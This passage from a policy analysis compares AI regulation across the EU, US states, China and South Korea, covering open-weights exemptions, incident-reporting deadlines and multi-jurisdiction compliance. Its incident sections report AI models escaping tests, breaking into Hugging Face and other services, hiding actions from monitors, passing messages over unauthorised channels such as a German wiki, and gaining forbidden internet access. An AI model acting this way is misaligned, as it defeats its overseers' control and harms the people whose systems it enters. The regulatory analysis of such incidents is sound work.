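| California, New York, Illinois | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
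| US federal review | Reportedly exempt | Reportedly exempt |
| China | No filing for the weights alone; Chinese developers must check the export rules | The same |
| South Korea | No safety duties; services must inform users and label output | The same |

Only the EU treats the two releases differently. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model gets no benefit from the exemption, however permissive its licence, and must finish its European risk assessment before publishing. The developer of the smaller model avoids a good deal of paperwork but could lose the exemption through one careless licence term.

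### When another company fine-tunes the model and sells it

Suppose a company in Lyon downloads the 37-billion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of job applications and sells it as a recruitment tool. The fine-tuning takes about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.13% of the original compute. This is far below the Commission's one-third guideline, so the original developer remains the model's provider. It keeps its exemption even though the Lyon company charges for a product built on the model. The Lyon company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that start in December 2027.

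The Lyon company will need to know how the model behaves, but under the exemption the original developer doesn't have to prepare documents for it. The company has to rely on whatever the developer has published, and should check that this is enough before building a product. A company that retrains the model heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version can't use the exemption if it charges for that version.

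The one-third guideline works badly when someone removes a model's safeguards. A company could remove the refusals from the 400-billion-parameter model with a tiny fraction of the original compute and make it much more dangerous. The one-third threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could still treat that company as a new provider. If the Commission relied only on the guideline, the original developer would remain the modified model's only provider.

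A company that lightly fine-tunes either model has no frontier duties in the American states or South Korea, because both models stay well below the compute thresholds there. It has to file in China if it offers the fine-tuned model to the mainland public.

Liability for harm also tends to fall on the company that sells the product. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it can still be liable for defects in the software. The exception may not protect a large developer that publishes weights to attract customers, because doing so may count as commercial activity.

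### The case for open weights

Open models put downward pressure on prices. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have become more popular abroad because they are cheap and improving. Webster adds that customers can adapt the models and run them on their own servers, and that open release suits Chinese start-ups with too few chips to serve many users themselves.

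Published weights let researchers look inside the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same weights. If they use a model through an API instead, the company selling access can change or withdraw it at any time.

Independence from foreign suppliers became a stronger argument for open weights in June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models within hours. A bank in Frankfurt running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. But it would be independent only for the version it had already downloaded. Getting the next version would depend on the developer's willingness to publish it and, if the developer is Chinese, on China's export rules.

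### Should open models be exempt if they trail by months?

Opponents of an exemption worry first about misuse, but the evidence on current models is fairly reassuring. According to Webster, an American and British government analysis judged recent top Chinese models to be well behind the frontier in offensive cyber abilities. Expensive hardware also keeps the largest models out of many criminals' hands, though criminals can rent computing power or use smaller models.

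Supporters of exemption can argue that the gap between closed and open models protects people. By the time an open model can find a certain kind of software flaw, closed models have been able to find it for months, and defenders have had time to repair it. This delay helps a company that installs updates promptly, but it does little for a hospital two years behind on them and nothing against a danger that no update can fix, such as help with making a pathogen.

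The gap is also a poor reason to exempt open models from the US federal review. If the review covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, it already excludes a model that trails by months. The exemption would matter only once an open model caught up, which is when officials would have the most reason to test it. Testing before release also matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

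A better argument for the exemption is that the United States cannot make Chinese developers take part in a voluntary review, so testing would put American open models at a disadvantage. But a review of up to 30 days is a small burden, and officials can download and test Chinese models too, though only after release. Guancha notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government review of both open and closed models. His company would gain from stricter rules for its open competitors, but that does not make his argument wrong.

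The EU's division is more sensible. It spares developers of smaller open models the paperwork and keeps the risk duties for developers of the most capable ones. Its weak point is the compute threshold. A 37-billion-parameter model distilled from a much stronger one could stay exempt until the Commission designated it, and by then thousands of people might have the weights. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a short test for a few severe dangers before anyone publishes a model that performs about as well as the best open models, whatever its training compute. Less capable open models could keep the full exemption.

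## Reporting one incident under several laws

The developer of a hosted model can usually see what happened in an incident and then has to work out which authorities to tell. The same break-in can start a five-day reporting deadline in the EU but create no duty to report in California. Most of these rules are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

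### What counts as an incident

In the EU, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
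- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list doesn't include hacking. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, and gives its signatories a reporting deadline for each kind of incident. Companies that haven't signed have only the Act's general wording to follow.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

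- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth requires no actual harm. New York and Illinois largely follow California's approach.

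South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident, though the ministry's draft notice would add a staged procedure. In China, the Interim Measures require providers of services offered to the public to deal with illegal content promptly and report it to the authorities. General cybersecurity rules separately cover network incidents.

These definitions overlap little. If a spy steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code has five days to tell the AI Office, but the theft is not a critical safety incident in California. If a model hides its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary coding work, California may require a report even if no harm follows, but the EU's list probably doesn't cover it. A chatbot in Shanghai that writes banned political content creates a reporting duty only in China.

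### The deadlines

The table draws on METR's comparison of the European and American rules.

| Regime | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
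| EU Code | Follow-up to any of these | Interim reports at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
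| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| South Korea | Safety incident involving high-performance AI | None in the Act; staged reporting in the draft notice | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China | Illegal content on a public service | No fixed number of hours in the Interim Measures | The relevant authorities |
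| China | Network-security incident | Set by general cybersecurity rules | The relevant authorities |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The Code's deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's runs from discovery. According to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's law as first signed started the 72 hours when a developer learned of an incident or had enough information to reasonably believe one had occurred. Developers should plan for the same starting point under the amended law.

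### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the large developer of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples has signed the Code and already sells the model in Europe. In February 2027, the model acts outside its test environment and enters a software company's systems. It copies some private files, but nobody is hurt.

| Time | What the developer knows | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
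| Tuesday 2 February, 9:00 | An alert shows unusual activity during a test | No report yet; it stops the test, saves the logs and records the time |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The model entered the other company's systems | The EU's five days start; it warns the other company and begins checking the state definitions |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | Nobody is in physical danger | The 24-hour rule does not apply |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The model seems to have hidden its actions from the monitors | It treats the event as a possible critical safety incident in all three states |
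| Friday, 15:00 | The cause is still uncertain | It files in New York and Illinois, 72 hours after Tuesday afternoon |
| Sunday 7 February | The same | The AI Office's initial report is due, so it is safer to send it on Friday |
| Wednesday 17 February | More of the cause | California's report is due, 15 days after Tuesday |

The developer could argue that New York's 72 hours began on Thursday, when the evidence of deception appeared. Counting from Tuesday has little downside for the developer and avoids the need to make that argument.

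If the logs had shown no deception, the developer would not have had to report the incident in any of the three states. The model got out of control, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the model had instead entered a hospital's systems and endangered patients, the developer would still have to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident, because the 24-hour rule applies only to such incidents. It should call the hospital and the police either way.

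The authorities don't all need the same information. On California's form, the developer gives the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The AI Office eventually needs much more, including the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. If the developer sends the AI Office its initial report on 5 February and the incident is still unresolved, it must send an interim report by 5 March. If it resolves the incident on 1 April, the final report is due by 31 May.

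No US federal statute on frontier models requires a report. China's Interim Measures do not apply because the test was not a service to the mainland public. A developer with networks in China would still have to check the cybersecurity rules there. In South Korea, the developer should use its risk management system if the model counts as high-performance AI, but it has no fixed deadline.

### The July 2026 incident

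OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July and obtained limited private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. If the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to tell the AI Office.

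高 reports Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before their incidents became public. The officials did not say how long before. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they could both be right, since Benifei sits in the Parliament and may not have known what the companies had told the Commission in confidence.

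Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. The Office later asked both companies for more information.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters points in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* to the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

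The case for a duty to report is stronger because a released model was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. OpenAI says that an internal research model was responsible for most of the break-in, but that Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

It is also uncertain whether California's law covers the incident, since the break-in alone would not be enough. The models communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorised, which might support a claim that they deceived the company to get around its controls. California would also have to show that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

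### How reporting goes wrong

A company can miss a reporting deadline if it waits for its engineers to confirm the cause of an incident. If they take four days before calling the legal team, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois have probably passed. The engineer who first suspects that a model has reached an outside system should therefore alert the legal team at once. Customers should also know whom to call, since they are often the first to notice odd behaviour.

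Weak monitoring can delay a report much longer without breaking any deadline. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Deadlines that run from discovery give a company no reason to monitor more closely. Regulators can partly correct this by asking what staff knew and when. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen a model gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance.

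Inconsistent accounts are another problem. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable model in the Hugging Face incident as "pre-release". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference affects whether EU law applies, so a regulator is bound to ask about it. The same update disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Corrections like these are normal in an investigation, but a company that files in four places needs a single dated record of the facts and should send each correction to everyone who received the earlier version.

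Near misses are the easiest incidents to leave out of reporting. Over two months, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and passed messages to one another there. Outside researchers found the agents, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm.

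News outlets disagree even on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on it, whereas Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson mentions an incident report from OpenAI but does not clearly say which incident it covered, so one of the outlets may have misunderstood him.

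In the RubyGems incident, the software registry suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had filed no formal report by mid-September. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The definition permits a narrow reading because it sets no threshold for how much harm is serious.

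### Early reports or accurate ones?

An early report lets the authorities warn others while a warning is still useful. In the July incident, the owners of the four other accounts needed to know that someone had used them, whatever the explanation was. Under California's rule, a developer that made the connection on 20 July could have waited until 4 August to report, more than three weeks after the break-in began.

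The argument for waiting is that first accounts are often wrong, and companies fear that regulators will hold mistakes against them. A developer that files on the third day may not yet know which model was responsible. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that a report is "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures. The Commission can also fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

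Staged reporting answers most of this objection. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems expressly allow an incomplete first report (Taylor Wessing, 2025), and the Code provides for initial, interim and final reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A good first report can therefore be a single page that separates what the company has confirmed from what it suspects and gives a date for the next update.

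California would do better to adopt the 72-hour deadline and let developers complete the report later. Developers should report near misses separately, in a short quarterly list. If they had to file an urgent report every time a model tried something forbidden in a test, a small office could miss the dangerous cases among hundreds of trivial ones. A quarterly list would still let regulators see patterns, and they might have learned of OpenAI's observation from late May before July.

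## Running one compliance programme across jurisdictions

A developer that treated every law separately would write several safety frameworks and describe the same tests several times. To avoid this, it can apply the strictest rule everywhere, keep a common core of documents and add what each law requires, or hold a model back from jurisdictions where compliance is slow or uncertain. Anthropic has done all three with Claude.

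### The strictest rule everywhere

Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that Anthropic applies its marks in every country. It puts an invisible watermark in text and attaches signed metadata to images recording their origin. Text that Claude writes for a customer in Ohio can end up on a website in Lyon, so marking only European customers' output would miss much of what circulates in Europe.

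The same marks help meet the labelling rules in South Korea and Vietnam, but not China's additional rule on visible or audible labels. The work is mostly engineering. Anthropic has to update its older models and support the marks in its API, apps and coding tool, including for customers whose local laws don't require marking.

This strategy works when one rule is a stricter version of another, but the rules often require different things. China's filing tests check whether a model refuses banned political content, while the EU's Code of Practice addresses what an attacker could do with the model's abilities. A company that applied both worldwide would sell Europeans a model that refuses political content banned in China. It could also create new liabilities, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking any promise in its published framework, including one written to satisfy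 the EU.

### A common core with local additions

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a common core for their safety frameworks across jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI also treats the Code's model report and California's transparency report as the same document. Its American company is responsible for compliance in California and its Irish subsidiary is the provider in the EU, so material changes to the framework go before both companies' boards or their committees. OpenAI publishes these changes within 30 days.

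The combined text shows the limits of this approach. The Code normally calls for independent evaluators to test a model, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. This wording is safer in California, because a firm promise is enforceable there and, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is still unclear what counts as breaking a framework. But European readers learn little from it about how OpenAI meets the Code. OpenAI also calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it, although manipulation is one of the four risks the Code names. The AI Office may have received more detail in the full version.

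Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It keeps its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document that can go beyond the law. OpenAI does much the same with its Preparedness Framework. Keeping the two separate probably lets a company try new commitments with less risk that California will treat them as binding. But outsiders have to compare two documents to learn what the company has promised.

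### Holding a model back

The best evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

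The companies' reasons for delaying AI products in Europe mostly concern laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Meta said it could not offer upgrades to its Llama AI product in Europe for the time being. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Meta blamed the Irish data protection regulator's requests, which had hindered its training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no launch date. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

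GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found in the EU and UK mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most important barrier, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's duties on AI models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. The comparison with Britain mostly supports the companies. The UK has broadly the same data protection law, but its regulator quickly decided that Meta could train its models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, concludes that the problem is how the EU applies its law. GovAI found that delays became rarer over time, with none for publicly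 released models in the first five months of 2026. Still, Meta's high rate of delays suggests that a company's own choices matter too, since its rivals faced the same laws.

Delaying a model's release in the EU can be expensive. The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after its American release, although developers could use the API from the start. If a company that earns $3 billion a year in the EU lost a tenth of its business there to a rival during a 71-day delay, it would lose about $58 million. A developer that withholds a model must also clearly exclude its use in the EU to stay outside the Act.

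### A release calendar for the trillion-parameter model

Suppose a large American developer has signed the Code and wants to launch the trillion-parameter model in the United States, the EU and South Korea on Tuesday 5 October 2027. It plans to give the model to trusted partners two weeks earlier. Pre-training takes 12 weeks on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation. The calendar assumes the laws and the federal review stay as they were in December 2026.

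| Date in 2027 | Step | Source of the duty or request |
|---|---|---|
| January | Have disclosure statements on file | New York, Illinois |
| Monday 22 March | Approve the training run, which starts the two-week notification period | EU |
| Monday 5 April | Last day to notify the Commission | EU |
| Monday 12 April | Start pre-training | None |
| Monday 3 May | Confirm the safety framework; the AI Office gets the full text by 10 May | EU Code |
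| July | Begin internal use; include any risk assessment of it in the next summary to the state | California, New York |
| Friday 6 August | Give federal testers a near-final model for up to 30 days | US federal review, voluntary |
| Monday 9 August to Friday 3 September | Give outside evaluators 20 business days | EU Code |
| 6 to 20 September | Fix problems, repeat tests, decide whether to release, finish the reports | All |
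| Tuesday 21 September | Give trusted partners the model; have the transparency report ready | US federal review; the three states |
| Tuesday 5 October | Launch with the EU model report, documentation and training summary, and with Korean notices and labels; send Korea the risk results | EU, South Korea |
| Tuesday 26 October | Last day for the full model report, if the AI Office got an interim one at launch | EU Code |

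The most important date is 6 August, when both groups of testers need a nearly finished model. If they worked one after the other, the developer would need that model at least 72 days before launch. Testing in parallel reduces this to 44 days, and the calendar includes another 16 days for repairs. The developer should first get federal officials to agree to parallel testing, because their framework reportedly limits access to the model during the review.

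The early release to partners could bring other deadlines forward. Trusted partners would use the model in their own work, which probably counts as deployment under SB 53. The public transparency report would then be due on 21 September, two weeks before the launch. If a partner received the model commercially in the EU, the EU model report might be due that day too.

South Korea requires the submission only if the model meets all three conditions for high-performance AI. A launch in China would need its own timetable because the local partner should allow three to six months for the filing.

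### What one document can serve

| Material | Where the developer can reuse it | What still needs separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The three states; the public summary in the EU | The full text for the AI Office; South Korea's wider range of harms |
| Report on the model | The EU and the three states | Detailed reasons for release for the AI Office; machine-readable summaries for Illinois |
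| Capability tests | The EU, the three states and South Korea | The classified US benchmark; China's test questions |
| Training-data records | EU documentation and training summary; part of a Chinese filing | China's sampling of each data source |
| Incident log | Every incident report | Each authority's form and deadline |

Most of this is duplication, which costs money but does not force a developer to break one law in order to obey another.

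### Where the regimes really conflict

The most serious conflict is over foreign governments' access to models. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but the unpublished US framework may stop companies from sharing them. Conner raised this question, and it remains open. Even if the framework doesn't stop them, the Commerce Department could require an export licence before a developer sends the weights to Brussels or shows them to a European official in California.

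A developer in this position could face an EU fine if it obeyed the US government and criminal charges if it did not. It would almost certainly risk the fine. Before that point, it could ask Commerce for a licence and offer the Commission supervised tests through an API. Neither step would help under an order like the one against Anthropic in June. Froman recounts disputed explanations for that order, including that sharing a model with a South Korean company prompted it. If that explanation is right, a developer has good reason to ask American officials before it gives the AI Office access to an unreleased model.

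Chinese developers could face the same problem. If the Commission wanted its own copy of the weights, China's draft export rules might make the developer wait for Beijing's approval.

A provider may also have to cut off foreign customers under a US government order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with such an order in June. The AI Act's model chapter does not require providers to keep serving Europeans, so obeying the order would not violate it. Customers bear most of the harm, so their contracts should allow immediate suspension on a government's order, name a substitute model and settle who pays for the interruption.

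California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish an account of its model's risks, while federal testers may give the developer classified results. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because SB 53 lets the developer redact the classified results and still publish its own findings.

The states' public records rules could cause more trouble. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from disclosure, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds no equivalent exemption in the bill that amended New York's frontier law. In New York, a developer would probably have to rely on the state's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The developer should mark sensitive passages before filing, because a competitor or journalist may request the document.

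### Ways to avoid doing the work twice

California and New York let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk, as KPMG explains. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal rule, and the developer must declare that it will follow it. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. This option has little practical value for now, because no federal frontier law requires such reports. Developers that use it must still publish a framework and transparency reports.

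Shared technical standards can help with the framework. SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and Anthropic is certified to it. The certificate shows that an assessor found a working management system, but not whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon. It also creates no presumption of compliance in the EU.

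Cooperation between government testing bodies could save more time. Anthropic has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS reports that CAISI also has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A developer can cite unclassified results from such tests in its EU model report, but it must still do its own risk assessment.

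Real mutual recognition would mean that the EU or South Korea accepted another country's test and asked only about what that test did not cover. The Japanese parliamentary committee took a small step in that direction when it asked for Hiroshima Process reports to count toward any national reporting duty. Governments have not yet even agreed on who should get access to frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access as fragmented and largely improvised by the AI companies.

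### Do EU rules spread to the rest of the world?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on companies and laws elsewhere. Companies may apply an EU rule worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and foreign legislators may copy the rule.

Anthropic's worldwide marks are a clear example of the first kind. Its compliance framework is weaker evidence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cover harmful manipulation in the documents they use for SB 53, although the EU Code calls for this and no American state frontier law does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025, the year the Code appeared. They also added sections on misalignment and autonomous replication, so the Code may not have been the only reason.

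Vietnam's risk tiers are the best example of legislative copying among the laws compared here. The evidence of copying is much weaker for the American frontier laws. CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution", meaning that the same companies, researchers and civil society groups helped shape rules in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53.

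The timing also supports CSIS's argument. President Biden issued his executive order in October 2023, before the AI Act was final, and Anthropic had published its first scaling policy a month before the order. American legislators have sometimes gone further than European ones. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, a requirement EU legislators never seriously considered for the AI Act.

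It is unclear whether some similarities between American proposals and EU law reflect EU influence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention. His proposals do resemble the EU's rules, but American companies were already using outside evaluators before the EU's duties began.

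The EU's retreat from its rules may make them a less persuasive example for other countries. University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises research describing the rules as a "rigidity trap", hard to adapt but easier to remove. The postponement of the high-risk rules supports this criticism, but foreign legislators can still study how the duties for general-purpose models work.

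On this evidence, EU rules spread most easily through products that are costly to split by region. A company that can cheaply separate its European service may do so, as Apple did with Siri.

### Do regimes agree on methods but not on models?

CSIS found that jurisdictions agree on how to govern a model but disagree on which models to govern. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had passed 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's upper threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many of these models as the American threshold of 10^26. The real totals are probably higher, since outsiders can't estimate the compute of every model.

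There is less agreement on methods. The nine texts that CSIS compared share the same basic steps but differ on outside checks. Legislators in California and New York considered a mandatory third-party review and dropped it, while Illinois kept an audit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that follow the same general method also differ on how often to test, how large a safety margin to leave and what to do when a model becomes too dangerous. For example, some would pause development, while others would delete the model's weights.

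CSIS also included no Asian statute, which made it more likely to find agreement. South Korea would fit the pattern CSIS found fairly well, since the AI Basic Act applies similar methods to a different set of models. China's filing system and the US federal review would not, because both rely on tests by officials instead of a safety framework that the developer publishes.
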